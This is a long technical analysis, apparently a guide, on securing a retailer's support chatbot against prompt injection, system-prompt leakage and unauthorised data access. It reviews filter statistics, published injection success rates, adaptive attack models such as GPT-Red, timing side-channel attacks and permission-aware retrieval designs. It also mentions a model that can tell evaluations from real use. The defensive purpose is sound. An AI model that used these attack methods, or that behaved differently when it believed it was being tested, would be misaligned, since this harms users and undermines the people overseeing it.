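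Layer 3's measured success is partly circular. It blocks any answer whose similarity to the system prompt reaches 0.85, and the researchers counted a leak as successful at the same score. If the chatbot gave away its instructions in a paraphrase that scored below 0.85, Layer 3 would let the answer through and the researchers would record a failed attack. They also used the same model, Llama Guard 2, to block harmful answers and to judge whether an answer was harmful.

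The figures for legitimate questions are also odd, because Layer 1 alone interfered with 5.1% of them and all three layers together with 4.8%, although later layers can't release a message that Layer 1 has blocked. Ahmed and colleagues' explanation, that Layer 2 keeps injections from reaching Layer 3, doesn't apply to legitimate questions, which contain no injections. The difference is less than one question out of the 224 in the sample. With a sample that small, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%.

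Each attack was a single fixed message or document that nobody revised after a refusal. Ahmed and colleagues don't report keeping paraphrases of the same attack together when they split the data, so the classifier may have trained on close variants of the attacks it was tested on. Even so, 32 attacks got through all three layers. Twelve of them used phrasing that Layer 1 didn't recognise, and another eight used hints in retrieved documents instead of outright commands. The researchers attributed five more to attacks spread over several messages, which is hard to reconcile with a test in which every attack was a single message or document.

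### A filter that reads 100,000 messages a day

Even an accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate customers if attacks are rare. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 0.1% are hostile, and a filter catches 95% of the hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It catches 95 of the 100 hostile messages and misses 5. It also blocks 999 of the 99,900 legitimate messages. Fewer than 9% of the messages it flags are hostile. The general formula for that share is

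πc / (πc + (1 − π)w)

where π is the share of messages that are hostile, c is the share of those that the filter catches and w is the share of legitimate messages that it wrongly flags. With π at 0.1%, w has to be tiny. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one legitimate message in 1,050.

Layer 1 in the experiment did much worse than this hypothetical filter. At the setting the researchers chose, it caught 72.2% of attacks and flagged 5.1% of legitimate questions. On the same traffic, it would miss 28 hostile messages and block about 5,100 legitimate ones. The legitimate questions in the experiment were web searches chosen by keyword. Real customers could easily trigger more false alarms, for example by asking the assistant to ignore their last message.

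The five missed messages also understate the risk from a persistent attacker. If each rewording has a 5% chance of passing the filter, the attacker needs 14 messages for an even chance of getting one through. The model may still refuse it, but the attacker has learned which wording passes.

Flags are more useful when software counts them over a whole conversation. Ahmed and colleagues propose an alert when one session has several. Suppose the 100,000 messages are split into 10,000 conversations of ten, and false flags occur independently. Only about one legitimate conversation a day would then have three or more flags, while an attacker who sent ten hostile messages would almost certainly reach three. In practice, a customer with unusual vocabulary might set off the filter repeatedly, and an attacker can start a new session after every message. Ahmed and colleagues therefore also propose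 an alert when the share of flagged sessions rises across the whole site. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls too, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works.

### Injection figures from the developers

The models in that experiment are old. Developers have since trained newer ones to resist injection, and some publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new model. Schneier quotes a comparison, based on a Gray Swan test of indirect injection, from the card for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on two of its models, on 7 October. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives the scores for GPT-6 Sol. The table converts these results into rates of successful attack.

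| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Published by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 1 | 0.2% | Anthropic | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% | Anthropic | Schneier |
| Claude Mythos 5, Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.6% | Anthropic | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% | Anthropic | Schneier |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.9% | Anthropic | Schneier |
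| Muse Spark (Meta), Gray Swan test | 15 | 16.5% | Anthropic | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan test | 15 | 20.0% | Anthropic | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | Anthropic | VentureBeat |
| GPT-6 Sol, direct injection | Single score | 0.01% | OpenAI | Cross |
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect injection | Single score | 2.87% | OpenAI | Cross |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures aren't comparable, because the companies used different tests. The table doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol resists a hidden instruction less well than Opus 5, or that it has improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers also differ in how much they publish. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 covers four settings, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives one score, for known attacks on connections to outside services. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

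Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, but Anthropic notes that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. It also refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. A model can ignore instructions that a stranger puts on a web page and still carry out a malicious request from its own user, and the user of a public support assistant may be the attacker.

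A model may behave differently outside a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model that a support desk might well choose, reports that the model appears largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. So far, Anthropic has seen this affect the model's behaviour only modestly.

### Attackers who revise their attacks

A fixed set of attacks measures resistance to wording that somebody has already tried, but a determined visitor would adapt, reading each reply and changing the next attempt.

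OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that automates prompt injection testing. The company trained it against a group of defending models, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and the defenders earn one when they resist and still finish their task, so both sides keep improving. A model can get a top score on a fixed test and still have serious weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red, even though its latest models had already reached the top of the usual robustness tests.

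GPT-Red also attacked a real, model-controlled vending machine set up by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. After practising in a simulation, it cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum allowed, $0.50, ordered a new $100 item for the same amount and cancelled another customer's order. A shop's support assistant faces similar requests. If ordinary software enforced the minimum price, a higher minimum would have limited the loss however badly the model was fooled.

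OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct injection. But in Anthropic's comparison on the Gray Swan test, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for Sol. Both results can be right, because the Gray Swan test uses indirect injection, and training against one kind of attack may not carry over well to another.

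People find such attacks too. Participants in the competition reported by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) could revise their attacks as they went, and they broke every model at least once. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so that result comes partly from the developers themselves. Anthropic has written that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. But OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found working indirect injections against GPT-5.1 in more scenarios than its human testers did. If OpenAI's finding holds more widely, adaptive attacks will take little human effort, since a script could revise attacks as well as send them.

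Attacks can succeed much more often when the attacker sends even a few follow-up messages. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports tests of 15 commercial models without added filters. Success rates rose from 2.7% for single messages to 24.7% for conversations with GPT-5.4, and from 3.6% to 16.2% with Claude Opus 4.6. For three of Amazon's models, the rates were lower in conversations. Cisco's attacks included attempts to obtain hate speech and specialised advice, so many of them were closer to jailbreaking than to the theft of a customer's record. Cisco also sells security products for AI systems. The difference between single messages and conversations still matters for support assistants, because visitors can keep sending messages.

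### Whether anyone can eliminate prompt injection

The hopeful view rests on how fast attack success rates are falling. On the Gray Swan test, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, to 2.0% for Opus 5 in July. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that a well-trained model, combined with injection detectors and an automatic check on its actions, brings the rate down to about zero. Two years of training models to resist injection have weakened Ahmed and colleagues' argument that a better model can't replace structural defences. They based it on an experiment in which GPT-4o did only modestly better than the two small models.

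Strict limits on access also have drawbacks, since an assistant that can't open an order has to send the customer to an employee, who can be fooled too. If 100 hostile messages arrive each day and each has a 0.2% chance of success, one attack succeeds every five days on average. If each success is worth a $20 voucher, the company loses about $1,500 a year, far less than it would pay staff to approve every voucher. It is reasonable to rely on the model when the likely loss is this small.

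Filters and hardened prompts are harder to rely on when one successful attack can expose the whole customer database. David C doubts that injection can be fully prevented, but he considers training and filters worthwhile because they make attacks harder. He also recommends marking outside text clearly. He advises designers to put more effort into ordinary software that limits what the system can do, and to distrust any product that claims to stop injection. If the remaining risk is too great, he writes, the task may not suit a language model. He fears a repeat of the decade of breaches that SQL injection caused before safer defaults became common.

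Willison (2025) rejects the comparison people often make between a defense that stops 99% of attacks and other imperfect security measures that are still worth having. A programmer who correctly separates commands from data is fully protected against SQL injection, and can restore that protection by fixing any mistake. When a company's model gives way to 1% of attacks, there is no equivalent mistake for the company to fix.

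The developers of these defences are cautious too. The Decoder ran a headline saying that Opus 5 may have solved injection in the browser, but notes in the same article that OpenAI admitted last December that the problem may never be fully solved. Cherny's claim concerns Claude Code, a programming tool whose user normally wants it to behave as intended. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses hardened prompts and filters, but has also developed FIDES, a system that tracks the flow of information and enforces fixed rules on it. This suggests that Microsoft doesn't expect the filters to be enough.

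Broad access is unsafe even if the model never obeys an injected instruction. Tenable's researchers read other customers' card details by asking for reservations by number, and Instagram's attackers asked for a password reset. Xu and colleagues point out that neither injection detection nor better-trained models prevent knowledge extraction by themselves, because an attacker can do it with ordinary questions. In each case the model did what the visitor asked, and only a limit on what that visitor could reach would have stopped the attack.

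## Which documents the assistant should be able to search

Suppose the furniture retailer's documents are split into 1,200 chunks. Of these, 200 come from published pages, such as the guarantee and assembly guides, and 1,000 come from internal documents, such as repair notes, rules for waiving fees and supplier terms. The retailer has to decide which chunks the assistant may search when an anonymous visitor asks a question, because filters and instructions can't reliably stop the model from revealing text it has already received.

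### From inventory to expiry date

The retailer first lists every document that the indexing software could copy, including drafts, attachments and old versions. Each one needs an owner, a named employee who knows whether the text is current and which people may read it. If nobody will take responsibility for a document, the retailer leaves it out of the index.

The owner then chooses the document's intended audience: anyone, logged-in customers, all staff or a single team. The owner has to read the document to decide, because the folder it is in doesn't reliably show who should see it. A repair manual might have forty harmless pages and one page of supplier prices. The owner can split it in two or give the whole manual the stricter audience.

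Even when visitors may read a document, its owner decides separately whether to index it. An old press release, for example, is public but doesn't answer customers' questions, and it can push a useful passage out of the results. The owner also sets an expiry date for each indexed document, after which the software stops searching it. This is more dependable than a reminder, which a busy owner may ignore.

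| Document | Owner | Intended audience | Does the public assistant search it? | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee terms | Head of legal | Anyone | Yes | When the next version takes effect |
| Old press release | Press officer | Anyone | No, it answers no customer's question | None needed |
| Repair notes on torn seams | Repairs manager | Staff | No, unless someone rewrites them | After 12 months |
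| Rules for waiving fees | Customer service manager | Staff | No | At each quarterly review |
| Next year's price list | Sales director | Sales team | Not before publication | When the following list replaces it |

The inventory should also record who wrote each document, which helps keep planted text such as fake reviews out of the index. Researchers have paid little attention to defences at this stage. Xu and colleagues counted 42 attack papers mainly about planting content before the search, but only four defence papers mainly about the integrity of the knowledge base.

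### Only what the company would publish

An assistant open to anonymous visitors may search only text that the company would be willing to publish, because a patient visitor can copy much of a small knowledge base by asking ordinary questions. This rule settles most decisions about which documents to include.

The rule works well for an unpublished manual for a discontinued sofa. Nobody would mind if the manual appeared on the website, so the assistant may search it. The rule also works for stock levels in each shop. One answer about one sofa is harmless, but a competitor who collected the whole list every day could work out what sells. The rule catches this risk because the owner has to consider publishing the whole list, not just giving one answer.

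The fee-waiver rules are harder, because the retailer wants the assistant to apply them. Ordinary software can hold the rules and return only a decision, but a visitor can still learn about the rules from its decisions. If the software waives fees below some whole-dollar limit between $1 and $100, a visitor who can test any amount needs at most seven yes-or-no answers to find the limit. The software should therefore return decisions only for real orders, which a visitor can't freely invent.

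A company could let the model read everything and tell it what to withhold. In *Contextual Candour* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model with such instructions had a leakage rate of 46.5%. The rate fell to 33.8% when the same model checked its own answers, and to 10.4% when the stronger GPT-5.1 checked them. Training the small model for the task reduced leakage to 6.3%. *Permit* (2026) reports leakage rates of 9.0% and 42.2% for two smaller models that had the permissions only in their prompts, and 0.0% and 2.5% after training.

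Current commercial models would probably follow such instructions better than these small ones, but even a leakage rate of a few percent is too high when anonymous visitors can keep trying.

### Three ways to keep internal documents out of the search

The retailer can enforce its decisions in three ways:

- **Separate public index.** The retailer copies the 200 public chunks into their own index. The public assistant's service identity can open that index and no other.
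- **Pre-filtering.** All 1,200 chunks share one index, and each has a permission label. The search considers only the chunks that the visitor may see.
- **Post-filtering.** The software searches all 1,200 chunks, then removes any results that the visitor may not see before it builds the prompt.

OpenFGA's *rag authorization*, part of the documentation for a permission-checking system, calls post-filtering the most common approach. Post-filtering suits searches that return a manageable number of candidates.

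Suppose a visitor writes, "The seam on my sofa has torn. Will you repair it for free?" The assistant normally gives the model five chunks, and these are the five closest matches in the full collection:

| Rank | Chunk | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repair notes on torn seams | Staff |
| 2 | Rules for free repairs | Staff |
| 3 | Guarantee clause on stitching | Anyone |
| 4 | Supplier's terms for faulty covers | Staff |
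| 5 | Note on a faulty batch of thread | Staff |

Post-filtering removes four of them and leaves the guarantee clause. The model can tell the customer that the guarantee covers stitching, but it has no text on how to make a claim. Pre-filtering searches only the 200 permitted chunks, so it returns the guarantee clause and the next four public matches. These might include the claims page and the repair booking form. A separate index returns the same five.

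One chunk in six is public, so if the search returned five chunks at random, post-filtering would remove all of them about 40% of the time. Fetching more candidates helps, but the software would have to fetch just over 50 at random to have a 95% chance of keeping at least five. Real results aren't random, and questions about faulty sofas will match the internal repair notes especially well, so those searches might need even more candidates.

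In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) measured how this gets worse as an index grows. They fetched five times as many candidates as needed and then removed the forbidden ones. With 100 chunks in the index, the search found all the relevant permitted documents. With 1,000 chunks it found 10%, and with 50,000 it found 0.2%. These shares are inversely proportional to the size of the index. Such an unusually regular pattern probably reflects their synthetic data, so a company shouldn't expect the same numbers.

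*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Sibo Liu, 2026) compared ways of giving a personal assistant only the memories that everyone in a conversation may see. Post-filtering found exactly as many relevant items as filtering before the search. However, it fetched 20 candidates, and at most eight competing items were about other people, so the permitted ones always had room. The retailer has 1,000 internal chunks competing for places, so the result may not apply there.

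Pre-filtering can lose results too. Searches of large indexes often save time by following links between similar chunks instead of comparing the question with every chunk. If the filter permits only a few of the chunks along the way, the search can miss good matches. With 200 permitted chunks, the retailer can avoid this by comparing the question with all of them.

The designs also differ in what happens after a programming mistake. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that because the application chooses which passages to add to the prompt, it must check permissions at that step. With post-filtering, the database has already returned the forbidden chunks, so one faulty check lets them into the prompt. With a separate index, the public assistant has no permission to read the internal chunks.

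| Design | Chunks searched | Passages for the torn seam | What could expose an internal chunk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate public index | 200 | 5 | Someone adds it to the public index | A second copy to keep up to date |
| Pre-filtering | 200 of 1,200 | 5 | A wrong label or a missing filter | Accurate labels on every chunk |
| Post-filtering | 1,200 | 1 | A wrong label or a faulty check | Missing or thin answers |

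*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates post-filtering as insufficient on its own and separate indexes as strong protection for the most sensitive material. The drawback of separate indexes is that their number can multiply as a company adds audiences. A public assistant needs only one boundary, between what anyone may read and everything else, so a separate index is the best choice for the retailer. The staff assistant can use pre-filtering to separate one team's documents from another's, with post-filtering as a second check.

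### Measured leakage, answer quality and speed

Arceo and Narsing tested permission checks on 300 documents, divided equally among invented finance, engineering and legal departments. They then asked 300 questions meant to retrieve another department's documents. Permission checks reduced the share of questions that returned at least one forbidden chunk from 98–100% to zero.

In a test of 90 prompt injections, 62–80% retrieved forbidden text without access checks, and none did with them. Injected instructions can change what a model writes, but not which documents the database releases. This protection works only if the server does the checking, because a check in the browser would rely on the visitor's own software to apply the rule.

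Sibo Liu tested permission checks on 10,000 simulated conversation histories. Without the checks, search put forbidden items into 82% of the prompts, while none of the 200,000 prompts built with checks contained any. The checks also helped search find relevant items. On one type of question, search without checks found 97% of the relevant items when there were no competing items about other people, but only 62% when there were eight. With checks, the share stayed at 97% because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results.

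Where the software applies the filter also matters. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared a filter in application code with one in the PostgreSQL database, using 50,000 simulated documents. The application filter leaked on 0.2% of 1,000 queries, and the database filter on none. The simulation deliberately included typical programming bugs, so the 0.2% isn't an estimate of how often real filters fail. Even so, that rate would mean 20 leaks a month for an assistant that receives 10,000 questions a month.

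Restricting which documents the assistant can search doesn't make it noticeably slower. In Arceo and Narsing's system, permission checks added about 19 milliseconds, mostly to confirm who the user was, while a commercial model took three to seven seconds to answer. In Budigi and Sirigiri's test, a search filtered by customer and category took 0.46 milliseconds when done inside the database and 1.77 milliseconds when application code combined two searches.

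All of these researchers used invented data to test systems they had built or proposed themselves. Testing one's own system is normal in the field. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 papers on RAG defences and found that 108 reported an improvement, almost always in tests by the defence's designers. The zero leakage rates are still credible, because a chunk that the search never returns can't reach the prompt, but they depend on correct labels, which the tests mostly assumed.

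In their survey, Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that searching first and filtering afterwards exposes unauthorised text on 86.1% of queries, but they don't specify who sees the text. The figure probably counts text that the database passes to the filtering software, and a working filter would still keep that text from the model.

### Leaks through refusals, counts and response time

A visitor can learn something about a forbidden document without reading any of it. If the assistant replies that it can't discuss the document on closing the Leeds shop, it has confirmed that the document exists. The assistant should give the same answer whether a document is forbidden or doesn't exist.

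The number of sources shown can have the same effect. Suppose the chat window normally lists five sources under each answer, but post-filtering leaves only one when a visitor asks about the Leeds shop. If the same question about Bristol returns five, the visitor can guess that the retailer has internal documents about Leeds. A message such as "4 results hidden" would make this even easier to guess.

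Response time can reveal more than a single fact. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, recovered hidden database records by timing queries. PostgreSQL has a feature called row-level security that hides rows from users who may not see them. To save time, the database sometimes runs the user's query first and applies the permission rule to whatever it finds. The total time is then roughly

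time(Q, T) + time(P, Q(T))

where Q is the query, T the full table, P the permission rule and Q(T) the rows that the query matches. If nothing matches, the second part takes almost no time. If a hidden row matches, the user sees an empty result but waits slightly longer.

An attacker can use this delay to find a hidden value. If the value is a number between 1 and 1,000,000, the attacker asks for rows in the lower half of that range, and the delay shows whether the number is there. Each further query halves the range, so 20 timing tests find the number. The attacker may need to repeat each test several times to get a clear measurement. Espiritu and Cash then combined conditions on several columns to rebuild whole rows. They also recovered text from the search programs Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, whose relevance scores depend partly on how common a word is across all documents, including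 hidden ones. Espiritu works for MongoDB, which sells a competing database, but the paper passed review at the USENIX Security conference.

This qualifies Budigi and Sirigiri's claim that leakage is "not possible" when the database does the filtering. They tested which rows the database returned but not what a visitor could learn from the delay.

The timing attack would be difficult for a visitor to a support chat, because the attacker needs close control over the queries, and a model that takes several seconds to answer hides a difference of a few milliseconds. The risk is greater if the assistant has a tool that passes a price range or a date to a table that also holds internal data. With a separate public index, the search never touches hidden documents, so they can't affect the number of results, the scores or the search time.

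### How permissions get lost

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) points out that filtering by label and using separate indexes both need correct permission information at search time. That information can be lost at several points between the original document and the answer.

**Chunks without labels.** Software that splits a document into chunks may copy the text without its label. If the search treats unlabelled chunks as public, losing 1% of the labels exposes ten of the retailer's internal chunks. If it treats them as forbidden, a few public pages disappear from the results until someone notices, which does much less harm. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which defences remained vulnerable when 5–10% of the labels were randomly wrong. Arceo and Narsing label the document before splitting it, so every chunk inherits the label.

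Having a model work out permissions is a poor substitute for labels. *ARBITER* (2025) tested a model that judges whether a question and its answer suit the user's role. According to Liu and colleagues, the model scored 0.89 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. A simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

**Permissions that change after indexing.** If the repairs manager withdraws a document at 9 a.m. and the index copies permissions at 2 a.m. each night, visitors can still search the document for 17 hours. A change to a document's permissions must also be applied to every chunk made from it. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a method that copies permissions into the search index as account identifiers and filters by them at each query. Filtering doesn't help if the copied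 permissions are out of date, so a withdrawal should trigger an immediate update.

Companies also need to check whether deleting a document erases its embeddings. Liu and colleagues report that some indexes only mark embeddings as deleted. Until someone rebuilds the index, an attacker who obtains the stored embeddings can partly reconstruct the text. A visitor with only the chat window can't do this.

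**Summaries that mix sources.** Suppose software summarises the public care guide and the internal repair notes in one article about torn seams. Sibo Liu's rule is that the summary gets only the audience that all its sources have in common, so this one would be for staff:

audience(summary) = audience(source 1) ∩ audience(source 2) ∩ …

The retailer can avoid losing the public part by summarising each audience's documents separately. It should also record which documents each summary came from. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) lists this record among its requirements, because a company that discovers a wrong permission on a document has to find everything derived from it.

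To save money, a company may store answers in a cache and reuse them when someone asks a similar question. Suppose an employee asks the staff assistant about torn seams, and the answer draws on the staff-only rules for free repairs. If the public assistant shares the cache, the next visitor who asks about a torn seam could receive that answer, because the software returns it without running a search or checking permissions. The public assistant needs its own cache, or the software must check that a stored answer was meant for the same audience before reusing it for a similar question.

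**Connectors that copy a whole drive.** A connector is software that copies files from a company's storage into the index, often under one service identity that can read the entire drive. Unless it also copies each file's permissions, the index has no record that, for example, only the sales team could open next year's price list. The safest connector for a public assistant can read only one folder, where owners move documents they have approved.

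The retailer can test for all of these failures with a harmless document. It adds an internal page containing an invented product name to the drive, then runs a script that sends the public assistant a question about that product every day. If an answer ever includes information from the page, some internal text is reaching the assistant.

### When an internal note has the best answer

The strongest case against the publication rule is that it makes some answers worse. The repair notes might explain that thread from one batch is weak, that a customer can stop the tear with a simple stitch, and that the retailer sends a free repair kit. An assistant that searches only public pages would quote the guarantee and tell the customer to contact the repairs team. The retrieval experiments count how many permitted documents the search finds, so they don't measure how much a forbidden one would have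 helped.

Keeping internal notes out of the assistant's search can be expensive. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 questions a month, and 1,500 of them need those notes. If an employee spends six minutes on each, that takes 150 hours a month, or $3,750 at $25 an hour. Those customers also have to wait for a reply.

**Rewriting notes for publication** is usually the best option for troubleshooting. The repairs manager keeps the details of the stitch and the repair kit but leaves out the supplier's name and the cost. Suppose 40 rewritten notes would answer 1,000 of the 1,500 questions. At 75 minutes each, writing and approving them would take 50 hours and cost $1,250. They would save 100 hours a month and pay for themselves in about two weeks.

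The retailer then has to keep two versions consistent, and competitors can read one of them. The legal department may also object to a public page that admits a batch is faulty. A model can draft the rewritten notes, but an employee has to decide which facts to leave out.

**Redaction** means removing the sensitive details and keeping the rest of the note. It takes less writing time but works less well. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG systems and found that when to redact depends on where the leak would occur. Redacting before indexing keeps the details out of every later step, but the note may be harder to find without them. Redacting after the search avoids that problem but leaves the full text in the index. A public assistant should use only notes redacted before indexing, even if it finds some of them less often.

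Liu and colleagues cite work in which removing names and similar details reduced the search's recall by up to 35%. A more selective method still left leakage rates of 0.17 on medical questions and 0.33 on questions about Enron emails. Business secrets are harder to remove than names because they have no standard form. If the retailer deletes "$80" from a rule about waiving fees for customers who complain twice, visitors can still learn that complaining twice can get a fee waived.

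Removing copied wording from the finished answer doesn't solve this either. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that deleted runs of eight words matching a protected source. The filter stopped longer passages from appearing word for word, but an attacker who adapted three questions to the replies still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one small model.

**Restricting notes to human staff** suits fee waivers, supplier terms and fraud checks, where the details that help answer a question are the ones that must stay secret. An employee can search the internal notes with a staff assistant and then write to the customer. This option costs the most per question, but an employee may notice when a customer keeps asking about the limits of a rule. If the staff assistant drafts the reply, the employee has to check it for internal details before sending it.

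The retailer can sort the 1,000 internal chunks gradually. It can log the questions that the public assistant passes to staff, group them by subject, and start with the notes that employees use most often to answer them. Some of those notes may be internal simply because nobody considered publishing them, and their owners can release them unchanged.

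## Which records and actions each visitor should reach

In each conversation, the furniture retailer has to work out which records belong to the visitor and which changes the visitor may make. It can't use the rule of searching only publishable text to decide who may see an order, because it would never publish one, yet the customer who placed the order needs to read it and may want to return the goods.

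### Three designs for the retailer's chatbot

In their case study of a furniture chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat text entered in the chat as the main danger. The attacker may be the customer, or someone who tricks the customer into pasting text that tells the chatbot to look up the customer's data and hide it in a link or an image address. To protect other people's orders, the researchers suggest asking for the customer's credentials when the model tries to start a return, or blocking the model from anyone else's data for the whole session. They then weigh three designs that limit what a message can make the model do.

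The loosest restriction is a topic classifier that refuses any message not about furniture. It turns away few genuine customers, but it classifies each message as a whole, so an attacker can get an unrelated request past it by adding a question about sofas.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues favour two stricter designs. In the **action-selector pattern**, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions. Ordinary software carries out the chosen action and sends the result straight to the customer. The model never reads the result, so an instruction hidden in an order's delivery note can't influence it. For the retailer, they suggest a list of approved requests. Software computes an embedding m of the visitor's message and compares it with the embedding a of each approved request:

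similarity = (m · a) / (‖m‖ ‖a‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and falls as the meanings diverge. If the best match is close enough, the software runs that request. An attacker can word a message so that it matches the wrong request, but this does little harm if every request on the approved list is safe to run. However, the chatbot also blocks any reasonable request that nobody thought to include.

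Whether a listed request is safe can depend on who makes it. One of the listed examples gives the customer a link to their last order. If the linked page requires a login, a stranger gains nothing from the link. A request like "Cancel order 7301942" is safe only if the software also checks that the order belongs to the person asking.

In the other favoured design, the **context-minimization pattern**, the software deletes the visitor's message before the model writes the answer. In one example, a visitor asks for a quote on a new car and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query for current offers. The software then deletes the message, and the model writes its reply from only the query and the results, without the discount instruction.

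An instruction could still remain in the query if it allows free text. For a medical chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues close this gap by making the model fill in fixed fields instead. The reply then can't address anything the fields leave out. If a customer returning a sofa mentions that they can't lift it, the return instructions wouldn't cover this unless the retailer has added a field for help with collection.

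### "Return my order"

Suppose a customer signs in to the retailer's website, opens the chat and types, "Return my order." The login creates a session, a record on the server that links their browser to customer number 48213.

The model calls a tool that lists recent orders. The tool has no field for a customer number, so the server adds the number, 48213, from the session. Microsoft's *LLM Prompt Injection Considerations With Tool Use* (2024) illustrates the reason with an assistant that searches bank transactions. In the faulty version, the model fills in the user ID, the dates and the search term, so a user can prompt it to enter someone else's ID. In the corrected version, the model fills in only the dates and the search term. *How to pass run time values to tools*, from the documentation for LangChain, a popular framework for building assistants, gives the same advice.

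The order database checks ownership itself. If the assistant connected under a service identity that can read every order, a single tool missing the customer filter would expose them all. Microsoft therefore recommends passing the customer's identity with each request, so that the database can return only that customer's rows.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) writes the confused deputy problem in terms of a set R of permitted pairs. It arises for a resource s when

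(user, s) ∉ R but (agent, s) ∈ R

If the agent's permissions during a session are never wider than the user's, no resource meets both conditions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend treating the user's rights as the maximum and reducing the agent's permissions further where possible.

The retailer can limit the fields that the tool returns. To arrange a return, the model needs the item, delivery date, price and status. It doesn't need the address, payment details or delivery notes. Leaving out the notes also keeps their free text out of the prompt. For example, if the tool returns a lamp and a $450 sofa that arrived 12 days ago, the model asks which one the customer wants to return.

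The customer chooses the sofa, and the model calls a second tool to propose a return. This tool accepts only a reference to one of the listed orders and a reason from a fixed menu. It uses a database account that can only create return requests, while the lookup tool uses a separate account that can only read orders. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from a widely used list of security risks, warns about tools that are meant to read data but connect with an account that can also change or delete it.

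The separation can fail if one agent passes work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a second agent that handles finance, without saying that the user authorised only reading. The payment service accepts the valid credential and pays. If the retailer has a separate agent for returns, every request to that agent must carry the customer's identity and the limits of what the customer has authorised.

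Ordinary code now applies the return rules. It checks that the 30-day period hasn't ended and that the sofa wasn't made to order and hasn't already been returned. It takes the refund amount from the order. A model would apply these rules poorly, because customers can argue with it. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) built a system that poses as customers trying to get around a company's refund and cancellation policies. It was more effective than conventional jailbreaks, and the simple defences they tested gave only partial protection.

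The code also limits where a refund can go. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use tools, includes an attempt to redirect a refund. It pairs this attack with four legitimate requests, because a company may have several acceptable ways to pay a customer back. The retailer's code allows two, the original card and store credit.

Finally, the website shows a panel with the sofa, the $450 and the last digits of the original card. The software builds this panel from the order, and only the customer's click confirms the return. The server gives the request a unique number so a double click can't produce two refunds. The retailer issues the refund after the sofa reaches its warehouse.

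### The same request for someone else's order

Suppose customer 48213 asks to return a neighbour's order, 7301942, and have the refund sent to a new card. We assume the worst case, in which the attacker has completely deceived the model and it will try anything he asks.

The model looks up the neighbour's order by number. The database searches only the orders of customer 48213, finds no match and returns the same response as it would for an order number that doesn't exist. The model then adds the neighbour's customer number to the request, but the tool has no such field and rejects the call. Next, the model skips the lookup and proposes the return directly, but the returns code checks ownership again and rejects it. The model also has nowhere to enter the new card.

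These checks cover only what the tools do. The model can still generate a false message telling the attacker that the refund is on its way, though no confirmation panel or return request exists to support it. The attacker can also make the model reveal its system prompt or write something embarrassing.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools a model may call, but none checks by default whether the values in a particular call, such as an amount or an account number, are allowed. Many companies would have to add such checks themselves. In a test with simulated payments, LangChain carried out an instruction to send a merchant's income to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic's program, ScopeGate, blocked the same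 call because the account wasn't on a list the operator had set.

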